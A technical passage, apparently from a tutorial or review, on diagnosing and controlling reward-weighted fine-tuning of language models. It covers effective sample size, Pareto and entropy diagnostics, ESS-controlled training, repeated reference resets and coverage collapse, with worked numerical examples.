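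A better formula wouldn't fix this, because eight wrong answers look the same whether the prompt has a 5% success rate or is impossible. For an impossible prompt, π* equals π_ref and an ESS of 8 is correct. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) makes a similar argument about related samplers that accept or reject each proposed sample according to its importance weight. Accurate and inaccurate simulations both have a nontrivial probability of passing diagnostics computed from such a sampler's output. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a comparable result for importance sampling. A test of whether the estimated variance is below some tolerance will very probably pass at a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. With eight wrong answers, the estimated variance of the success rate is zero.

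Computing ESS on more responses to the same prompt helps reveal the problem. If the developer pools 16 groups of eight, ESS averages 6.5% of the 128 responses, which implies that 1 + χ² is about 15, larger than the group size of eight. Pooling across different prompts wouldn't work, because each prompt has its own normalizer and success rate.

### A low ESS can also mislead

Elvira and colleagues show that a low ESS does not prove failure, so neither a high nor a low value is conclusive. They estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from weighted samples of other normal distributions. When the sampling distribution had the wrong mean, the formula overstated the true ESS in every case they tried. When it had the right mean but was too wide, the formula sometimes understated it. For moderately wide distributions, the weighted sample was even better than direct draws, so the true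 ESS was above N, but the formula can never give a value above N.

The running example has the same problem in large groups, where the formula gives 6.4% of N but the true value for the success rate is 47%. Step 3 causes the error. Correct answers have large weights, but they are typical under π*, so (f − m)² is small for them. Wrong answers are further from the average but have tiny weights. The product of w and (f − m)² is therefore much smaller than it would be if the two were unrelated.

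Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula doesn't take the samples themselves into account, so eight copies of one response have an ESS of 8. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, tested ESS on a target with five separate peaks, using five sampling distributions. With one distribution on each peak, ESS was 79% of the sample size. With all five on the same peak, it was still 73%, although the samples missed four-fifths of the target. Their alternative measure, which counts how many of the sampling distributions contribute something distinct, fell from 5 to 1 between the two cases. But it can't help with ordinary weighted fine-tuning, because with a single sampling policy the count is always 1.

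### The largest weight and the Pareto shape

One alternative is to look only at the largest self-normalized weight. Mousavi and Elvira describe its inverse as a more conservative kind of ESS. But for eight equal weights the inverse is also 8, and it averages 5.7 in the running example, the same as before to one decimal place.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. This diagnostic is not itself an importance sampling estimate. A sample is large enough only when the average share is small. The share can't be smaller than 1/N for a group of N responses, so small groups always fail a strict enough threshold. In the running example, the average share is 0.38 for groups of eight, 0.32 for groups of 64 and 0.16 for groups of 128. A developer who required a share of at most 0.05 would need several hundred responses.

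That improves on ESS, but it can still fail when successes are rare. For a prompt with a 0.1% success rate, the average share in groups of 64 is only 0.06, because 94% of the groups contain no correct answer. The target's success rate is 0.044 when it should be 0.129.

Another check is the Pareto shape k, which Vehtari and colleagues estimate from the largest weights when smoothing them. They found that importance sampling was very stable, with or without smoothing, when the estimated k was below 1/3. When it was above 0.7, even the error estimates were unreliable.

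Small samples need a stricter threshold for k. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for fitting Bayesian models, requires k to be below the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of samples. The threshold reaches 0.7 only at about 2,200 samples, and is 0.45 for 64 samples, 0.17 for 16 and −0.11 for eight. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains that a negative k predicts weights with an upper limit. A group of eight could therefore pass only if its fitted tail had an upper limit, and eight responses are too few to establish that the weights have one.

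If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weights are bounded and the true k can't be positive, but this guarantees only that the estimate will eventually converge. Since 0-or-1 rewards leave no tail to fit, the diagnostic is best reserved for reward models with continuous scores, and for checks where the developer samples a few thousand responses to a handful of prompts.

### An estimate based on entropy

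Phan and colleagues study another quantity that needs only the self-normalized weights w_i:

D_N = log N + Σ_i w_i log w_i

The KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is zero when the weights are equal and log N when one of the N responses has all the weight. As N grows, it converges to KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which measures how far exact training would move the policy.

They prove that its average over groups is always less than KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + log 2, whatever the group size and however heavy the tail of the weights. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess over KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is nearer 0.15 than log 2 (about 0.69). They also prove that the average is never less than KL(π_N ‖ π_ref), the distance that training on finite groups would move the policy.

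| Group size N | KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) | Average D_N | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| 32 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 2.31 |
| 64 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| 128 | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.31 |

For groups of eight, the average of 0.58 is a reasonable upper bound on how far training moves the policy, but it gives almost no information about how far the policy remains from the optimum. A developer who used it to estimate KL(π* ‖ π_ref) would put the exp(KL) threshold below two responses, when it is ten.

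The log 2 bound implies that π* must be far from π_ref if the average is high. For example, the value of 1.79 at N = 32 proves that KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is above 1.09. A low average is inconclusive, because π* may be close to π_ref or the groups may be too small to reveal the difference.

Developers who want to know how far π_N itself has moved can do better than an upper bound. Phan and colleagues give a sampling method that also provides a lower one:

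1. Draw a response, Y, from π_N by soft best-of-N sampling.
2. Draw M fresh sets of N − 1 reference responses. In each set, calculate the probability that Y would be picked if it were added.
3. Average these probabilities and multiply by N. This estimates π_N(Y)/π_ref(Y).
4. Take the logarithm, and average it over many independent choices of Y.

The expected result never exceeds KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) and approaches it as M grows. In the running example with N = 8, one fresh set per response gives −0.04, which is useless because a divergence can't be negative. Sixteen sets give about 0.36, just below the true value of 0.37. For the upper bound, Phan and colleagues found that averaging D_N over 16 groups was usually enough and that 64 groups tracked the true average closely. These bounds are useful for certifying that a policy has stayed near its reference, but they don't measure its distance from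 π*.

### Holding ESS at a set level

Some training methods use ESS to control training rather than to check it. FERPO, the robot-control method from Sanokowski and colleagues, draws 16 actions per state from the current policy and weights them by the exponential of their estimated value. A multiplier λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the average of log(ESS/N) falls below a chosen level, λ rises and the weights become more even. If it is above that level, λ falls. FERPO also rewards randomness in the policy, but without that term λ is β.

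Effective sample size (ESS) bounds the KL divergence of the target from the current policy. If e is the population value of ESS/N, then e = 1/(1 + χ²). Since 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), the KL divergence is at most −log e. At e = 0.65, the level used for walking robots, this bound is 0.43.

On 22 simulated control tasks, FERPO's average return was 897.7, compared with 891.0 for REPPO, which improves the policy by following the gradient of the estimated value. That difference is well within the noise. On eight manipulation tasks, the success rates were 95.7% for FERPO and 95.5% for REPPO. On four tasks with humanoid robots, FERPO was clearly behind, at 33.2 to REPPO's 34.6. So an ESS-controlled method can compete with a strong alternative, but these results don't isolate the effect of the ESS control.

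In a smaller experiment on two tasks, with 12 runs per setting, they adjusted λ to hold either ESS or the KL divergence between successive policies at one of four levels. Neither gave consistently better returns. They kept ESS control because it regulates the weights directly and because ESS varied less over time. These are sensible engineering reasons, and they don't require ESS to measure the distance to a target.

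### What a fixed ESS does to β

Holding ESS fixed means the developer no longer chooses β. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the population value of ESS/N is exp(−σ²/β²). Holding ESS/N at 0.65 therefore sets β to 1.52σ, and the target's average reward is always 0.66 standard deviations above the current policy's. One advantage is that doubling all the rewards doesn't change the target. But β is no longer a fixed penalty on moving away from the reference policy, because it falls whenever the spread of rewards does.

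With 0-or-1 rewards, the β that produces a given ESS depends heavily on the prompt's success rate. A population ESS/N of 0.65 corresponds to β = 0.62 at a 5% success rate and β = 0.53 at 50%. At 80%, no β reaches it, because even equal weights on the successes and none on the failures leave ESS at 80% of N. A controller applied to that prompt alone would keep lowering β toward zero. FERPO shares one multiplier across all states, so in practice easy states would lower β for the hard ones too.

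Groups without a correct answer add a further error. Suppose a controller with groups of eight holds the average of log(ESS/N) at log 0.65 on the 5% prompt. Two-thirds of the groups have no correct answer and therefore a perfect ESS, which raises the average, so the controller would settle at β = 0.37 instead of 0.62. At that β, the population ESS/N is only 0.24 and the target's KL divergence is 0.66, above the supposed limit of 0.43. If the developer chose 0.50 instead of 0.65, the controller would again lower β indefinitely, because the average can't go below log 0.52 at this group size.

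FERPO's continuous actions and values make such extreme cases less likely, but its toy problem shows the same weakness. With 64 samples from the current policy, the estimated update pointed the right way only 7% of the time, because the samples rarely reached the better region. Flattening the weights doesn't add samples from that region. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) combines estimates from two sampling distributions in proportion to their ESS, so a distribution that missed the best actions could get the larger share.

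### ESS for outdated samples

ESS is more reliable when the weights correct for outdated samples than when they come from rewards. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which some processors generate responses while others train the model. This saves time, but the responses come from a copy of the model that is several updates old. Each response therefore gets a weight π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the older copy.

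With a lag of up to ten updates, ESS fell before training failed. A few responses came to dominate each update, the KL divergence between the two copies rose sharply, and accuracy dropped. The method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of current ESS/N to its value in synchronous training, so a fall to a quarter of the normal level halves the step. It caps the weights at 8 for training but computes ESS from the uncapped weights, since a cap would hide the problem. It also subtracts a baseline chosen to minimize the variance of the update.

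The table compares the method with synchronous training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Task | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, with lag | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The lag was ten updates for the first two tasks and two for the third. In a separate test, training remained stable with a lag of 128. The ESS rule and the baseline each improved stability on its own. Using a learning rate ten times lower also reduced the risk of collapse, but the model learned more slowly and was less accurate.

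ESS works here because it measures the main risk, which is that a few ratios become enormous. Poor coverage is less of a risk because the old and new models are usually similar, so the samples cover most of what the new model would write. A group of eight wrong answers doesn't make ESS misleading either, since these weights don't depend on the reward. An ESS near N means that the two models assign similar probabilities to the sampled responses, which is the information the method needs. These results don't show that ESS can tell whether reward-weighted training has reached π*, because Huang and colleagues don't use a KL penalty in these runs, so there is no π* to reach.

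### Changing the group size

A more direct test is to change the group size N, keep β fixed and see whether the trained policy changes. If N is large enough, π_N is close to π*, and doubling N should have little effect on the policy's average reward or its KL divergence from π_ref. If either still rises when N doubles, N was too small for π_N to be close to π*.

The comparison should use the same responses each time, or a larger N would also mean more data. A developer could draw 64 responses per prompt and train four models from the same starting point, splitting each prompt's responses into groups of 8 for the first model, 16 for the second, 32 for the third and 64 for the fourth. The loss should be averaged over each prompt's groups to keep the prompt's total weight the same, and each model should get the same number of updates, so that only the denominators differ.

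If training reached its target on the running example, the success rate would climb from 32% to 83% across the four models, a rise too large to mistake for convergence. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from groups of eight to groups of 16 would raise the trained model's success rate only from 98.7% to 99.2%. Real models may stop well short of the minimum, so the developer also needs a few repeated runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

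The results should be split by the reference model's success rate, because an average over mostly easy prompts could look flat while the hard ones were still changing. For very hard prompts, the ratio is more informative than the difference. At a 0.1% success rate, increasing N from eight to 16 raises the target's success rate from 0.8% to 1.4%. The rate nearly doubles along with N, as happens when groups are far too small, but the 0.6-point difference looks negligible next to ordinary noise. Detecting it would take thousands of test responses, and the test can't detect anything for a prompt that the reference model solves in none of its 64 samples.

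## What repeated rounds of sampling and weighting converge to

Doubling the group size tests a single round of training, in which every response comes from π_ref. Most current training has many rounds, each starting with new responses sampled from the latest model. Weighting those responses by exp(r/β) treats the latest model as the reference policy, so each round of weighted fine-tuning resets the reference. Resampling alone doesn't change the target, since online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a fixed π_ref still has π* as its target however often it samples.

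### The number of rounds sets the KL coefficient

If every round is exact, the first reaches a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The second multiplies that policy by exp(r/β) again, and after T rounds the result is

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(T r(x,y)/β).

This is the KL-regularized optimum for β/T. If β changes between rounds, the values of 1/β add. In the running example (a 5% success rate and β = 0.2), one exact round raises the success rate to 0.887, the optimum for β = 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.999, the optimum for β = 0.1. The second round lowers J from 0.425 to 0.402 because the added penalty for diverging from π_ref exceeds the added reward.

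A stated β therefore means little without the number of reference resets. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note that the training of DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models resets the reference. Rounds that stop after a few gradient steps move the policy less than the formula implies, so the overall coefficient is hard to calculate in practice even when the number of resets is known.

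With more and more exact rounds, the policy approaches π_ref restricted to the highest-reward responses. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove a more general result for weights that are linear in the return, the total reward that follows an action. Their update multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and divides by the average for that state. Repeating it leads to a policy that maximizes expected return, under these assumptions:

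- Each update is exact, with no neural network to approximate the policy.
- Rewards are positive and vary continuously over a closed, bounded set of states and actions.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.

With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall in expected return shrinks at least geometrically. The exact update also converged smoothly in a small grid world when run from 100 random starting policies.

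For a single response with a fixed reward, linear weights give a policy proportional to π_ref r^T after T rounds. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the better one has a probability of two-thirds after one round and 99.9% after ten. With 9 added to both rewards, its probability after ten rounds is only 63%. The probability approaches 1 in both cases, but a developer who stops after a fixed number of rounds gets a very different policy if 9 is added.

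Exponential weights have the same limit if each response's reward is fixed, but not if rewards are random. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the second gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, so the first is better on average. With weights of 3^r (β = 0.91), the average weight is 3 for the first action and 3.67 for the second, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing the worse action by 1.22. If both actions start out equally likely, the probability of choosing the worse one rises to 55% after one round and 98% after 20.

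### An undershoot that becomes an overshoot

Weighting samples within a finite group moves the policy less than exact weighting would, so small groups partly offset the effect of extra rounds. But the two errors don't reliably cancel. The table shows the target's success rate with β = 0.2 and groups of eight, assuming each round averages over many groups and the policy reaches that round's target.

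| Reference success rate | π* | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.600 | 0.074 | 0.441 | 0.979 |
| 5% | 0.887 | 0.323 | 0.938 | 0.9995 |
| 50% | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

On the 5% prompt, the model is far short of the optimum after one round and past it after two. J after the second round happens to be close to the maximum, at 0.422 compared with 0.425, but the third round lowers it to 0.402. On the 1% prompt, the model is still well short of the optimum after two rounds and far past it after three, so no single stopping point suits both prompts.

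Larger groups increase the overshoot. With groups of 16, two rounds take the 5% prompt to 0.993 instead of 0.938. Repeating the group-size test over several rounds therefore measures how close the policy is to the optimum for β/T, and a policy could pass while still being far from π*.

### Reaching π* in smaller steps

By the same arithmetic, T exact rounds with the coefficient set to Tβ end at the original π*, and each round changes the policy less than a single round with coefficient β would.

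Splitting the work into several rounds can greatly reduce the number of responses needed if rewards are normally distributed. Suppose their standard deviation is 4β, so that s = 4. A single round would have to raise the average reward by four standard deviations, which takes at least several thousand responses per prompt and realistically several million. Four rounds at 4β would each raise the average by one standard deviation and leave the spread unchanged, so s = 1 in every round. At s = 1, a dozen responses per prompt are enough for the number of responses to exceed nearly all the weights.

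A dozen is too few to reach π*, though, because later rounds magnify earlier errors. A finite group gives too little probability to the highest rewards, and those are the responses that later rounds need most. For large N, the final average reward falls short of the optimum by about

(e + e² + e³ + e⁴)/N ≈ 85/N

standard deviations. The largest term, 55/N, comes from the first round. If training had stopped there, that round's error would have been only 2.7/N. Even so, staging is far cheaper. A shortfall of 0.1 standard deviations takes roughly 850 responses in each of four rounds, or 3,400 in total, while a single round would need about 360 million.

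The saving is more modest in the running example, where the main difficulty is finding a correct answer at all.

| Plan | Group size × rounds | Success rate of final target |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 16, β = 0.2 | 16 | 0.518 |
| Two rounds of 8, β = 0.4 | 16 | 0.670 |
| One round of 32, β = 0.2 | 32 | 0.714 |
| Four rounds of 8, β = 0.8 | 32 | 0.774 |
| Exact weights | – | 0.887 |

More rounds of eight would not close the gap completely. When the weights are nearly equal, a self-normalized group moves the policy by (N − 1)/N of the exact step, because each reward is compared with an average that includes it. A very large number of tiny rounds therefore ends at the optimum for βN/(N − 1) instead of β. With groups of eight, that coefficient is 0.229 and the success rate is 0.807. The factor is the same for every prompt and reward distribution, so a developer could correct for it by setting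 β an eighth lower. That correction wouldn't work for the bias of a single large round.

These figures leave out the error from fitting a neural network. The logarithm of π_T/π_ref is the sum of the changes made in each round, so a fitting error in one round stays in the total unless a later error cancels it. If the goal is only to maximize reward, later rounds can correct for it. For this goal, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* gives a bound in which each round shrinks the remaining failure rate and then adds a new error.

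In that bound, the new error grows with the square root of the largest factor by which one round can raise a response's probability within the policy class. In the running example, one exact round needs a factor of 17.7, whose square root is 4.2. Using four exact stages lowers the largest factor to 3.1 and its square root to 1.8. Smaller steps therefore reduce the damage from each fitting error, but more steps are needed. Each step also requires new responses and another training run, which adds back some of the work that a fixed file of responses avoids.

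### How sequential Monte Carlo chooses the steps

Statisticians use the same idea in sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a set of samples through a series of intermediate distributions. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, describe a common series that, for π*, becomes

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x,y)/β),

with λ rising from 0 to 1. At each step, the algorithm proposes new samples, multiplies their weights by a correction for the move and the new target, and may then resample in proportion to the weights. Resampling duplicates the good samples and drops the poor ones.

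A widely used adaptive version chooses each new λ so that the effective sample size (ESS) falls to a set fraction of N, and shortens the last step to end exactly at λ = 1. For normal rewards with s = 4, keeping ESS at half of N takes five steps. Unlike holding ESS fixed throughout training, this method ends at the KL coefficient the developer chose, and the ESS target affects only the number of steps.

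The adaptive rule has the same weakness as ESS. A group of eight wrong answers has the maximum ESS at every λ, so the rule would immediately set λ = 1. A developer would need to choose λ from a much larger sample, and probably use the same value across prompts.

The two methods also treat errors differently. Choi and colleagues train a neural network to propose samples, but their weights include the probability of each proposal, so a poor network makes the weights more uneven without changing the target distribution. Repeated weighted fine-tuning usually omits this correction, so whatever the network learned becomes the reference for the next round. Choi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic distributions and the shapes of a small molecule, so their experiments don't show how well the correction works for language models.

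### Coverage collapse

Resetting the reference can also be deliberate. Huang and colleagues want to maximize reward, and they argue that resets help policy-gradient training do so. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts needed to sample a best response, which is one divided by the probability of a best response, averaged over prompts. Lower is better, and the running example has a value of 20.

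Their first theorem shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can ruin good coverage while its average reward rises. It concerns one prompt with three kinds of response, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept:

- The best response has reward 1 and a starting probability of 1/6.
- The second-best has reward 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3.
- Many others have reward 0 and share the remaining half.

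Each gradient step changes a response's score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The second-best response starts out twice as likely as the best one, so it gains faster and takes probability away from it. By then the best response is so rare that its gradient is almost zero. Reaching a reward within ε of the maximum and staying there takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this slowdown, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a reward that close to the maximum.

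Exact weighted fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. In the same simple model, its gradient changes each score in proportion to π*(y) − π_θ(y), which stays large when a response that π* favors has become rare. Coverage collapse is therefore a reason to prefer the weighted loss to a policy gradient with a fixed reference, provided the developer can find the rare responses.

### What reference resets guarantee

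Huang and colleagues instead suggest a strong KL penalty toward the latest model, with repeated resets. Let C be the original model's coverage. Their main theorem requires the KL divergence from each round's trained policy to its exact target to be at most

1 / (64 C T² log(eT)).

The final average reward is then within β log(2C)/T of the maximum. For most prompts, every intermediate policy produces a best response at least half as often as the original model.

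For C = 20 and four rounds, the tolerance is only 0.00002, and the guarantee about intermediate policies covers at least 68% of prompts. In the four-round plan for the running example, the first round uses groups of eight and misses its exact target by a divergence of 0.004, nearly 200 times the tolerance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the plan could still work, but the theorem doesn't cover groups that small.

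The complete guarantees, which also bound the number of samples and gradient steps, mostly assume a simplified model with fixed features and a reward that is linear in those features. Under these assumptions, regression with an estimated normalizer needs a group size that grows roughly as 1/ε, while the mean-reward version needs only one extra response but requires smaller steps.

The experiment uses a toy problem with 102 responses and exact gradients. The best response has reward 1, one other has 0.8, and the rest have 0. With a fixed reference and β = 0.042, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With β = 1.28 and a reference reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every ten steps, it took 520.

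The second of these runs fits the formula for repeated rounds well. It had completed 29 rounds, and 1.28/29 is about 0.044, almost the same as the fixed coefficient. The resets let training reach a similar policy more easily, but they don't keep the policy near the optimum for β = 1.28. Further rounds would keep lowering the overall coefficient.

### Responses that disappear along the way

With exact rounds, two responses with the same reward stay in their original proportion to each other, however many rounds are run. Real rounds use finite samples, which can miss a rare kind of response. If one approach to a problem appears in 0.1% of responses, a sample of 64 misses it 94% of the time. Training then raises the probability of other responses, which usually lowers the probability of the missed approach. If its frequency falls to 0.01%, the next 64 responses have less than a 1% chance of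 including it. If π_ref is fixed, each new sample has the same chance of including it as the first.

Average accuracy can keep rising while this happens. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) review evidence that reinforcement learning often improves success on a single attempt but narrows the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. They also derive the optimum for a model that needs only one success in k attempts. For 0-or-1 rewards, it is the ordinary optimum with β divided by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the optimal success rate on one attempt. With k = 4, this raises β from 0.2 to 0.35 on the 5% prompt and to 1.4 on the 50% prompt, whereas extra rounds lower β on both.

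A developer who wants π* can correct the drift as for any other sampling policy, by multiplying each raw weight by π_ref/π_t, where π_t is the latest model. Suppose the success rate in the running example has overshot to 0.938 after two rounds of eight. A correct answer then has a corrected weight of 7.9 and a wrong one 15.4, so an exact round would bring the success rate back to 0.887, and further exact rounds would keep it there.

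But changes in wording that build up over the rounds also affect this ratio, so the correction can bring back the large weights that small steps were meant to avoid.

A partial correction may be enough if there is time for several rounds. Separate KL penalties toward the original model (with coefficient β_0) and the latest one (β_t) make the ratio less extreme. If each round optimizes this objective exactly, the model converges to the optimum for β_0, whatever β_t is. With both coefficients at 0.2, the running example's success rate is 0.391 after one round, 0.691 after two and 0.807 after three, and it approaches 0.887 without overshooting.

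Neither correction can restore a response that the latest model no longer produces, because there is no sample to weight. Drawing half of each round's responses from π_ref, and weighting all responses against the mixture of π_ref and the latest model, would keep an approach that π_ref uses 0.1% of the time in at least 0.05% of the samples.
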